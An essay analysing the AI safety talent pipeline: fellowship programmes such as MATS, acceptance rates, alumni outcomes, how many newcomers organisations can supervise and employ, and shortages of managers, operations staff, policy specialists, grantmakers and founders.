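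Employers pay most attention to how a fellow performed during the fellowship, and they learn this from someone who vouches for the fellow. In interviews for MATS in late 2025, John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They found working with a candidate themselves, or hearing from a colleague whose standards they knew, far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A MATS mentor has watched the fellow work for months, and the employer may well know how generous that mentor's references usually are.

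This makes the choice of mentors very important. MATS calls its system a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. Its staff therefore don't need expertise in every kind of research. An employer who trusts these choices can do much less vetting.

Some interviewees found that even three months often wasn't enough to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. This is a strong argument for the extension, during which fellows have to manage more of their own work. Others wanted four-week trials designed purely for hiring, which would let them try out four or five times as many people but produce less research.

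Interviewees also asked for a standard form on which mentors would rate each fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Such a form would probably help less than they hope. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four scales, and a single factor, roughly the mentor's overall opinion of the fellow, explains 60–70% of the variation. Mentors who think highly of a fellow tend to give high marks on every scale, so an employer who wants to know about independence in particular would probably learn more by calling the mentor.

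The emphasis on proof also affects what fellows work on. Three months of thinking about a hard problem might make someone a better researcher, but a quick experiment with a clear result is easier to show an employer.

### What other fellowships do differently

| Programme | Main difference from MATS | Details |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Remote and part-time, without a stipend | Accepted about 300 people in one 2025 round |
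| Astra | One longer stay | Six months, full-time, in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| ERA | Smaller, with more governance research | 24 fellows in summer 2026, 17 of them on the two governance tracks |
| LASR | Fellows write a paper as a team | About 13 weeks, full-time, in London, with a stipend of about £11,000 |
| Pivotal | Open to people at a slightly earlier stage | Mentored research, on a similar level to ERA |
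| GovAI | Concentrates on governance | Many links with ERA and other policy fellowships |
| Anthropic Fellows | The company that provides the mentors can hire the fellows | Four months at about $3,850 a week |

SPAR doesn't provide housing, offices or stipends, so it can take far more people. Its mentors choose participants by their own criteria, according to its advice to applicants. But a mentor who sees someone's work over video for a few hours a week can tell an employer less about that person. SPAR is therefore better suited to training people and finding out who should go further, and MATS recommends it to applicants who need more research experience. SPAR may not stay easy to get into for much longer. Commenters on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* disagreed about whether it was still less competitive than other programmes, although its latest round had more than 80 projects.

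The personal *Programs Directory* mentions LASR's team papers. Unlike solo projects, these give fellows practice in working with others, which most jobs require, but an outsider can't easily tell who did what. A good reference from the supervisor therefore matters even more.

A company that runs its own fellowship can judge fellows' work directly, without an outside reference. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% then joined Anthropic full-time. One project described by Anthropic found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. A "student" model trained on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred owls acquired the same preference, provided that both had started from the same base model. Fellows receive about $61,600 over sixteen weeks, at the weekly rate given in *Anthropic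 Fellows*, a blogger's note on the programme. MATS pays less than half as much per week, but also provides free housing and meals.

People in the field don't always rank these programmes the same way. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows on the top level of a grid, and SPAR, ERA, LASR, Pivotal and GovAI on the level below. One commenter thought putting SPAR beside ERA was "wild", and preferred to distinguish unpaid part-time programmes, competitive full-time ones and a small elite. The post's author used an AI model to fill in the grid and admits that any placement is debatable.

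### Three per cent odds and 2,000 graduates

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Many programmes accept less than 3% of applicants. If every programme accepted 3%, that many graduates would mean about 67,000 to 83,000 applications. The field is far too small for each application to come from a different person.

An acceptance rate is the share of applications a programme accepts, and most serious applicants apply to several programmes. Suppose ten programmes have 30 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all ten. Each programme accepts 3%, but together they have places for 30% of the applicants. Because decisions depend partly on luck, it makes sense to apply widely, which lowers every programme's acceptance rate further. The rates are therefore a poor guide to anyone's chance of eventually getting in somewhere, though they are a good guide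 to reviewers' workload.

MATS has become much harder to enter. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone. Kidd later put the rate at about 15%, and by summer 2025 it was 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. The summer 2026 figures give a rate of 5.4%.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that several fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Their organisers may be right that the remaining applicants aren't good enough, but applications are such weak evidence of later performance that leaving a place empty means missing a chance to find out. Filling a place is also a smaller commitment than filling a job, because it ends after a few months.

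### What the 80% figure covers

MATS's best-known result is that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. MATS reported this figure in 2025 for alumni who had finished before that year, and it includes work on AI security. Over 200 of them were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Redwood Research. About 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. The newest figure on MATS's website is 75%, for those who finished before 2026.

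The fall could mean that recent graduates are having more trouble finding safety jobs. If a third of the people in the new figure finished in 2025, and 80% of the others still work in safety, then only 65% of the 2025 graduates do. But the 2025 graduates have also had less time to find jobs, and MATS may have changed how it calculates the figure.

The earlier alumni survey gives more detail about how alumni moved into jobs, though only 72 people (46%) answered. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those in this group who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If they were typical of the group, about a third of all respondents had accepted one. Independent research, which 29% of respondents were doing, is often much less secure than a job.

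Other fellowships may not do as well as MATS, which is prestigious and can choose people who would impress employers anyway. Even three MATS cohorts the size of summer 2026's would total 360 people, less than a fifth of the year's expected graduates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions a separate estimate of around 80% for several fellowships, but treats it with caution and predicts lower figures for short or remote programmes.

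The larger difficulty, as with Horizon, is that nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship. Kidd has said that many people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience. He thought junior researchers would, without MATS, apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there.

Like Horizon, MATS could learn more from the people it nearly accepted. In summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Applications predict later ratings so weakly that these people probably differ little from those who only just got in, and MATS could compare the two groups' careers after two or three years. The comparison would partly measure MATS against its rivals, because some people on the waiting list will have joined Astra or another fellowship, but it would still be better evidence than a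 count of alumni.

For now, the best available evidence is alumni's own opinions. Only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in job applications. But one alumnus thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their previous job, and another came away feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community. MATS has continued to collect such opinions from its fellows, but they can't replace a comparison group.

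### One fellowship after another

If people often moved from one fellowship to another, fellowships would have become a place to wait for a permanent job. Public profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine competitive programmes, collected in 2025, give a rough idea of how common this is.

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
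| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Nearly four in five had done only one fellowship, and a second fellowship is not always a sign of trouble. The programme most often paired with MATS was SPAR, with 13 people, and MATS advises going from part-time research to a full-time fellowship. ERA's figures look similar, since twice as many people did another fellowship after it as before it. One reader of the data argued that a fellowship is simply paid support for changing careers, which takes some people three months and others six.

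But the figures probably understate the problem. Some of the 647 were still in their fellowships and had not had time to start another, and the data predate the large cohorts of 2026. About six of the 24 people in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* mention other mentored programmes in their biographies. One of them already had a PhD in alignment and had completed both LASR and MATS. The biography doesn't show whether that person wanted to explore a new subject or couldn't find a job. Fellowships could find out by asking applicants who have already done one whether they also applied for jobs.

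*Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises people applying for AI safety jobs and fellowships to find something useful and do it without waiting for approval, if they can motivate themselves, have savings and expect powerful AI soon. Its author started moving into the field full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months concentrating on applications. Commenters pointed out that people with children or student loans can't afford to work for nothing or rely on a series of short fellowships. One thought the real obstacle was a lack of money for jobs, which more training would not fix.

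MATS has responded with a longer program, the Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026 and pays experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months. One track offers a two-year staff post as an alternative to a PhD or a postdoctoral job. Another is open to MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", among others, which suggests that some graduates need somewhere to work while they wait to join one. A two-year post is much more secure than a series of three-month ones, but the Residency takes at most 30 people a year, compared with the 2,000 or more who finish a fellowship.

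## How many newcomers the field can supervise and employ

Fellowships can grow much faster than the organisations their graduates hope to join. If organisations hired everyone expected to finish a fellowship in 2026, the field would roughly triple in a year. Some graduates will go back to a degree or an old job, but the rest need jobs and, in most cases, someone to teach them. A field's absorption capacity is the number of newcomers its organisations can employ and supervise well in a given period.

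### The smallest of four numbers

A newcomer has to be good enough for the work, and an employer has to find that out. After that, an experienced person needs time to supervise the newcomer, and somebody has to pay the salary. Each of these sets its own limit:

newcomers per year = the smallest of (qualified applicants, qualified people employers have time to vet, places under a supervisor, funded posts)

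Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 qualified applicants a year. Employers have time to identify 600 of them, supervisors have room for 300, and there is money for 250 posts, so 250 people enter. If a donor pays for 100 more posts, only 50 more people enter, because supervisors have room for only 300. A recruitment campaign adds nobody, because the field already has more qualified applicants than it can supervise or employ.

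In the formula for a funnel, doubling any conversion rate doubles the output, whereas here a change has no effect unless it raises the smallest of the four numbers. These numbers are partly linked. Senior researchers often both interview applicants and supervise staff, so an extra week of interviews means a week less supervision. Money can also buy supervision if senior people elsewhere would move for it.

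### A hundred supervisors

In another invented example, 100 senior researchers each supervise three juniors, or 300 in all. After three years, one junior in five becomes senior, and the others leave or move to work that needs no supervision. This adds 60 senior researchers, bringing their number to 160. The table compares this result with what four possible changes would produce.

| Invented case | Seniors now | Places now | Seniors after three years |
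|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 300 | 160 |
| Ten times as many applicants | 100 | 300 | 160 |
| One junior in four becomes senior | 100 | 300 | 175 |
| Four juniors per supervisor | 100 | 400 | 180 |
| 30 seniors recruited from outside | 130 | 390 | 208 |

If there were already enough good applicants to fill the 300 places, having ten times as many changes nothing. Recruiting the 30 outsiders adds 90 places immediately. Three years later, the field has 48 more seniors than it would have had without them: the 30 recruits and 18 people they trained.

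The example also shows why a field can train far more people than it can employ. If juniors stay for three years, 300 places provide 100 openings a year. If the same 100 supervisors each took three fellows for three months, three times a year, they would produce 900 graduates a year. There would be nine graduates for every opening, even if every programme worked well.

In practice, some seniors leave. If 10% of the original seniors left every year, only 73 would remain after three years, and the field would have 133 seniors in total instead of 160. Supervisors also differ in how many people they can help. In the winter 2024–25 cohort at MATS, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, as in the example, but in the previous summer's cohort the median fellow shared with only one. Some newcomers teach themselves and never need a place, so more applicants would probably produce a few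 more seniors even without more places.

A larger pool might also help employers find people who learn faster, though mentors' ratings of fellows at MATS did not rise as entry became more competitive. The mentors may have raised their standards as the fellows improved.

### The diagnosis in 2022 and 2023

In 2019 Kulveit called senior people's time the scarcest resource, and by 2022 and 2023 the shortage of mentors was a regular topic on the movement's forums. A large number of rejected applicants can mean that a field has all the people it needs, or that it needs many more but has too few people to teach them. In the second case, an applicant who gets in and is willing to mentor others is especially valuable, but the long odds might discourage that person from applying.

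Berggren (2023), in *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?*, asked why programmes were turning away people who seemed qualified when so much money was going into community building. Abby Hoskin replied that AI safety and AI governance were young fields with few experts, and that interest had recently grown because the problem had become much easier to see. People also wanted the experts to do the work themselves as well as teach it. Another commenter quoted Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, whose summer fellowship accepted about 5% of applicants, as saying that GovAI now had to "reject people who actually seem really promising".

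A month later, Marius Hobbhahn was hiring for his new organisation, Apollo Research, and had more good candidates than jobs. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one counted those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. He had no solid method for either guess, and as a founder he had an obvious reason to think new organisations were needed. By his figures, most of the unused talent was useful only to an employer with time to teach.

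Hobbhahn thought making AI safe might take as many people as the Manhattan Project (130,000) or the Apollo programme (400,000). He estimated that 100 to 500 people were working on alignment in 2023, so the field would have to grow about a thousandfold. If powerful AI arrived around 2040, the field would need to grow tenfold every five years. He expected it sooner and preferred tenfold growth every two years.

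Growth on that scale is very hard to achieve through apprenticeship. In the example above, the number of seniors rises by 60% every three years, or 17% a year, and takes nearly 15 years to grow tenfold. Even if every junior became senior, the number of seniors would only quadruple every three years. That is just fast enough for tenfold growth in five years, but tenfold growth in two years would be impossible. To grow that fast, a field would have to shorten the training, give each supervisor many more juniors, or bring in senior people from outside.

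Hobbhahn expected readers to object that new organisations would have no mentors. He agreed that mentorship was a huge bottleneck, but pointed out that every senior person started as a junior one. He thought many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, because they had managed people elsewhere or had good research intuitions. Others who could mentor were in comfortable jobs at big AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. A new group could begin by replicating or extending other people's research while it learned to do its own. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a standard starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year.

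His plan deals with the shortage of supervisors partly by accepting less experienced ones. Nobody has measured how much worse the resulting research would be. The plan also needs funders to agree. A senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy commented on the post that AI safety was a top priority and that spending would grow, but that someone who tried to start an organisation after reading it might not find it easy to raise money.

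Mentors' opinions of their fellows suggest that a lack of places was only part of the problem. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS asked mentors what the fellows they had evaluated could achieve within a year. They thought 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team and 16% could found an AI safety organisation. The other 59% may not have been ready for such a job, or their mentors may have thought them capable but unlikely to get an offer because there were so few jobs.

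### What employers said in late 2025

Teichman's interviews for MATS also give the fullest account of how a shortage of supervisors affects hiring. The 23 interviewees worked at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies that MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. Most worked on technical safety, so the findings on governance come from fewer people. The report summarizes impressions and is not a quantitative study.

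According to the report, even organisations with money to hire often lack senior people to supervise new staff. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality falls, and an organisation that grows too fast may overwhelm its senior staff. Organisations therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute from the start, usually experienced researchers. They also try to avoid bad hires, who would use up supervision that someone better could have had, so they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on the judgment of a colleague they trust.

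Each employer acts sensibly in hiring people who already work independently, but when they all do this, few organisations train anyone to that level, and the shortage lasts longer. Hobbhahn observed in 2023 that most industries expect new staff to contribute little for the first few months and treat that time as an investment, while AI safety organisations could hire people who were useful from the first day. He thought this was comfortable for the organisations but a bad sign for the field. An organisation that trains a junior bears the whole cost, and a rival may then hire the person. That is a good reason for donors to pay for the training instead, as they do with fellowships.

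MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since it runs a fellowship and the report ends with an appeal for donations. The interviewees were people who hire or fund, and rejected applicants might have described the problem differently. But the account fits what employers had been saying for years, including employers in the older debate about vetting.

One reader asked how accurate the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had been. Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, but he had the impression that they were right about the general direction.

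### How much a known referee counts

Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 could name up to two referees, so MATS can partly test whether contacts in the field help. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation ended up on at least one mentor's list of people to accept, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants.

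That comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom had dropped out or failed at an early stage. Only three of them made a mentor's list. Without them, the 7.2% rises to 8.9%. Applicants with a referee in the field were therefore roughly twice as likely to be listed, but they probably also had more relevant experience. Among people on the empirical track whose applications reached the mentors, the referee alone was a poor predictor of who would be listed. Using it to guess which of two applicants a mentor would list, and tossing a coin when it didn't distinguish them, would give the right answer about 57% of the time.

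Referees were an even weaker guide to how well people did once they got in. In the previous cohort, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, mentors gave the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee an average of 7.65 out of ten, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Once the analysis controlled for reviewers' scores of the applications, the type of referee did not help predict mentors' ratings. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, about half a point less than the rest. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

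These results don't refute what employers told Teichman, because MATS looked at where a referee worked, whereas an employer who phones a trusted colleague learns what that colleague thinks of the applicant. But they are a reason to be cautious about MATS's suggestion to show mentors more prominently which applicants have a referee in the field. Only 11% of applicants had one, and people usually have to work with someone in AI safety to get one. Giving referees more weight would therefore favour insiders, and there is little evidence that insiders perform better.

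### Remedies and what they would change

The organisations that MATS interviewed made six suggestions. The last column of the table shows which of the four limits each would mainly affect.

| Suggestion | How it would work | Limit it would mainly raise |
|---|---|---|
| Longer evaluation | Employers watch candidates in realistic conditions for more than three months | Vetting |
| Four-week work trials | Employers try out many candidates briefly, purely to decide whom to hire | Vetting |
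| Standard mentor evaluations | Mentors rate each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence on one form | Vetting |
| Shared large codebases | Fellows practise on the kind of code that AI companies use, with several people changing it at once | Qualified applicants |
| Placements in policy | Fellows join real policy work in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks | Qualified applicants |
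| Broader strategic training | Fellows study forecasting, the economics of computing power, and which dangers are plausible | Qualified applicants |

None of these would directly add a supervisor, although the report describes supervision as scarce. They might free up some of the current supervisors' time. A newcomer who can already find their way around a large codebase needs less help, and avoiding a bad hire saves a senior colleague's time. Another hope in the report is that people trained in this way will eventually mentor others, but that takes years.

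Work trials would take up senior researchers' time in the short run. If an employer tries five people for one job, and each four-week trial takes three hours of a senior researcher's time a week, the trials take 60 hours in total. That may be less time than a senior researcher would spend supervising the wrong person for a year. Three months fits only about three trials in a row, so the fourfold or fivefold increase that interviewees hoped for would also require larger groups or lighter supervision.

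Four weeks may also be too short, since Open Philanthropy's staff usually needed about two months in the 2018 trials. A brief trial can show whether someone works well with a team on an assigned task, which may be enough for an engineering job. It is less suitable for choosing someone who must set a research direction alone. People with jobs or children would find it harder to join a trial than to send an application.

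Applications are a weak alternative to trials. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found no application item that strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts it covered. It concludes that a good process can at best identify the people unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. It would make sense to use applications to rule out the weakest candidates and trials to choose among the rest.

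Employers could also avoid testing the same people repeatedly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes with similar requirements keep a common database of promising applicants they had to reject, or let someone who narrowly missed a place at one go straight to interviews at another. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* similarly proposes that employers share applicants, a practice already common in some industries. This would save reviewers and applicants time, but a shared list would spread one programme's mistakes to the others.

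### Where supervision is not the limit

The summer 2026 figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* show several limits within one programme.

| MATS, summer 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 |
| Got as far as a work test or interview | 519 |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's list | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

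MATS's counts of the people who reached the mentors differ, with another of its analyses giving 1,059. Because mentors could vet only a limited number of applicants, MATS used automated grades to turn away people who had passed the first screen, about a thousand on either count. The mentors then listed 189 people for 126 offers, or three for every two. This ratio is below the lower end of Hobbhahn's range, but the number of suitable people was probably higher than 189, since a mentor with one place has little reason to list ten names.

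MATS has plenty of willing mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for about 223 fellows, while MATS planned to take only 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor.

Mentors whom MATS trusted were harder to find. Twelve advisers scored the mentor applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least seven, along with some who scored between five and seven and worked on neglected subjects. It ended up with 38 mentors. Some of them took fewer fellows than MATS had offered, and the cohort had only 77 fellows even after MATS turned to its waiting list. Mentoring someone for three months is also a much smaller commitment than employing them, and many people who are willing to mentor have no power to hire.

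MATS has found ways to get more from its existing mentors. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor estimated that MATS's research managers had freed up four productive hours. Mentors estimated that their own mentoring had improved by 18% on average, which suggests that a fellowship trains some supervisors as well as fellows. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, research managers are also hard to find, although they needn't be outstanding researchers. Recruiting experienced people from other fields would add supervisors faster, and AI systems that do junior work could reduce the number of juniors who need supervising.

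*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 programmes that prepare people for AI governance and policy, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these programmes had unfilled places, and more supervisors would not help them. They need better-prepared applicants if too few are good enough, or better vetting if reviewers are overlooking good ones, and acceptance rates can't show which they need.

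Organisations with enough money and supervisors may still not hire newcomers. MATS heard that some large, established organisations clearly could have taken more people but were prevented from hiring them by internal headcount rules. AI companies also fill many safety jobs from within. Building safety measures into a finished product means making it less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. This work requires years of engineering experience and knowledge of the company's own systems, so companies tend to choose engineers they already employ. Newcomers from fellowships have a better chance of getting research posts, but there are fewer of these than the companies' total safety hiring would suggest.

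Small organisations can grow quickly when they decide to. Longview Philanthropy's grantmaking team went from four people to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that growing any faster might lower the quality of their work. Both teams grew far faster than the 17% a year in the example of the hundred supervisors, probably because they could hire people who had learned their skills elsewhere. But a team of four that triples adds only eight jobs, and MATS alone now accepts 15 times that many people in a single cohort.

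## Which roles the programmes fill and which they leave empty

A field can have too many applicants for one job and too few for another. Most AI safety fellowships train researchers, but one more good researcher is of little help to an organisation that needs someone to run its hiring. By 2026 many people in the field were complaining that the pipeline left organisations short of managers, operations staff, policy specialists, grantmakers and founders.

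### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about what kinds of people technical AI safety teams needed. It wanted to check a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders.

MATS sorted people into three types. Connectors, such as Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, come up with original ideas about what to study, and they link theory with experiments. Iterators, such as Neel Nanda, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers understand research well enough to do some themselves, but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Experienced researchers often fit more than one type.

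| Who was hiring or funding | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
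| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for work on a few promising existing agendas |

The claim about research leaders was true mainly of mid-sized organisations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than new ideas. Few employers wanted another Connector, although many inexperienced Connectors were applying to MATS.

One reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations form around one Connector's ideas, so the demand for Connectors may come from organisations that don't exist yet. MATS had deliberately said little about such organisations.

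The ranking also depends on whether one asks how many people each role needs or which single hire would help most. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said its most important vacancy was for managers. One of the people who wrote up the MATS interviews replied that a manager makes room for five to ten Iterators and accounts for about half of the team's output, so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. A training programme should still produce several Iterators for each manager, even if the manager is the more valuable hire.

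When MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, technical teams still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, especially in policy. Teichman, who did the interviews, added that AI companies now wanted Iterators with exceptional judgement about what to research. A fellowship that bases its training on current vacancies may therefore prepare people for work that AI will soon do.

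Ryan Kidd of MATS told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that training Amplifiers was the field's "low hanging fruit" and that relatively few MATS alumni had taken such roles.

### How research fellowships lead to other jobs

Chris Clay complained in 2025 that the pipeline was over-optimised for researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for other kinds of work, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

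He described something close to a feedback loop. Newcomers see research fellowships as the recognised way into the field. The fellowships choose people who are good at research and give them knowledge of the field, contacts and references. When an organisation later needs a manager or a policy adviser, former fellows look like the safest candidates, and their success strengthens the impression that research is the way in. Someone who narrowly missed a research fellowship may have been far better suited to government work than the people who got one.

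Clay imagined two applicants for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other got an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thought many employers would see the first applicant as more committed.

A commenter with a lot of hiring experience would also have chosen the researcher, but for a different reason. The commenter argued that a researcher can learn to manage on the job, whereas a manager without a technical background may never understand the research well enough to set priorities. Clay said this had changed his mind. The argument is convincing when the job is managing researchers, but much less so when it is head of finance.

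The same commenter gave some evidence for the loop. They had hired at least four people who looked less committed to the movement than either of Clay's applicants. They thought two or three of these hires might well have been rejected if the person reading their résumés hadn't happened to see what was impressive about them. By contrast, employers already know what doing well at MATS looks like.

Being a research fellow doesn't prove commitment to AI safety. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that half of recent MATS fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended two cohorts thought this was somewhat true, but also thought most fellows were very concerned about the risk.

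Research has more training programmes partly because a weak research project usually wastes only a mentor's time. Poor operations work can do an organisation real harm, so employers are reluctant to let beginners practise it.

### Hundreds of applicants, few of them qualified

In April 2026 Kairos, which supports student groups and runs SPAR, and the Berkeley research centre Constellation argued for training more generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and people who run fellowships. In their post, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, they count about seven programmes for work other than research, with around 300 participants a year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows.

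The post also estimates that a few hundred people in the field do such work and a few thousand do research, so the two kinds of training are about the same size relative to the number of people already in each kind of job. The gap is clearer for particular roles. The seven programmes include ones for journalists, founders and policy staff, but the post estimates that only 5 to 10 field-building generalists are hired each year through the existing routes.

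Its other evidence comes from hiring. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five are qualified. These figures are anecdotes from employers that the post doesn't name. They also depend on the meaning of "qualified", which here is general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety.

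Requiring all three can eliminate nearly every applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people apply and one in five has each quality, independently. Only about two applicants have all three (300 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.4). If the employer is willing to teach new staff about AI safety, 12 applicants qualify. In reality, committed people are more likely to know the field already, so the difference would be smaller.

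Kairos and Constellation accept that outside professionals can fill "hard" operations jobs, such as finance and law. They think "soft" ones, such as managing a fellowship, require enough knowledge of the field to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. For senior operations jobs, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers want people who are both experienced and committed, but mostly find people who are one or the other.

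Kidd told Haimes, however, that MATS had seen no shortage of qualified operations applicants and had recently hired only 2–3% of those who applied. He considers Amplifiers a separate group, closer to technical programme managers in the software industry, and thinks the movement has wrongly called everything except research "operations". This loose use of the word may explain some of the disagreement about whether operations staff are scarce.

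Critics say employers are looking in the wrong places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claimed there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety and effective altruism. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or professional network. A commenter disagreed, citing the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about four million members and chapters in every state. The commenter added that labour, religious and social justice movements also have many organisers, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn.

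The commenter's argument is stronger. Kairos and Constellation say that motivated junior people can learn the work fairly quickly, and their programme lasts three months. If a recent graduate can learn enough about AI safety in that time, an experienced organiser probably can too. Employers would still have to judge whether the organiser cared about the problem.

### Policy and security specialists

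Programmes may teach the wrong things for policy work. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates didn't know how Congress differs from the executive branch or which agencies exist. People learn much of this by working in government, so a placement such as Horizon's prepares them better than a policy research project done alone.

Some obstacles are unrelated to training. A government job may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many policy jobs are in Washington or Brussels. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data suggesting that employers particularly want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. But policy organisations have published very little about the people they need, so it is hard to say how large the shortage is.

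The figures are clearer for information security. According to an analysis cited in the same post, nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills, yet very few AI safety programmes teach them.

### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in early 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked on AI safety grants and together gave away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He thought funders were missing good opportunities because they lacked the staff to investigate them.

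In May, Coefficient Giving appealed for applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when a strong candidate declined an offer, it often hired one fewer grantmaker. It had extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has assessed grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled. Hazell had told him the field needed grantmakers with about six years' experience. Alexander argued that, if so, appeals like this one should state the requirement, because otherwise thousands of bright people would apply in vain. He could also name five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary assessors directed millions of dollars to such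 groups after a month or two of work.

Luke Muehlhauser replied for Coefficient Giving that his team had hired four people straight from university or soon after, and that all four had directed large sums within 18 months. But the team could take only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time working out which projects were missing and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

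The shortage therefore depends partly on how much work a funder chooses to do for each grant. Coefficient Giving could spend more with its existing staff if it gave larger sums to organisations it already trusts, but it thinks some of that money would do more good if it funded new projects.

The number of grantmakers may also have grown since Hazell's estimate. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 43 people working on grants in Coefficient Giving's AI teams and 10 in Longview Philanthropy's AI programme. Together, these come close to the top of his range, although some of them may not investigate grants. 80,000 Hours still expects, in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, that a lack of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years. But anyone who began training for the job after the May appeal would have found no open roles in mid-October on the careers page of Coefficient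 Giving, the largest funder.

### Is there a shortage of founders?

Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status and pay than the people who build organisations. Applications for MATS fellowships were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, but the number of working researchers by only 1.25. At those rates, applications would grow almost sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would only double. New organisations could employ more of the applicants. Kidd admitted that he had less evidence than he would like and, as a founder himself, a conflict of interest.

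Several commenters on the post were unconvinced. One thought that existing organisations such as Anthropic and DeepMind could absorb plenty of people, so growth didn't depend on founders. Another said that founding an organisation was already prestigious and that beginners shouldn't be encouraged to try it, because a founder has to keep judging what is worth doing, without a mentor and often without clear feedback. The same commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone else asked whether Apollo Research had one when it started.

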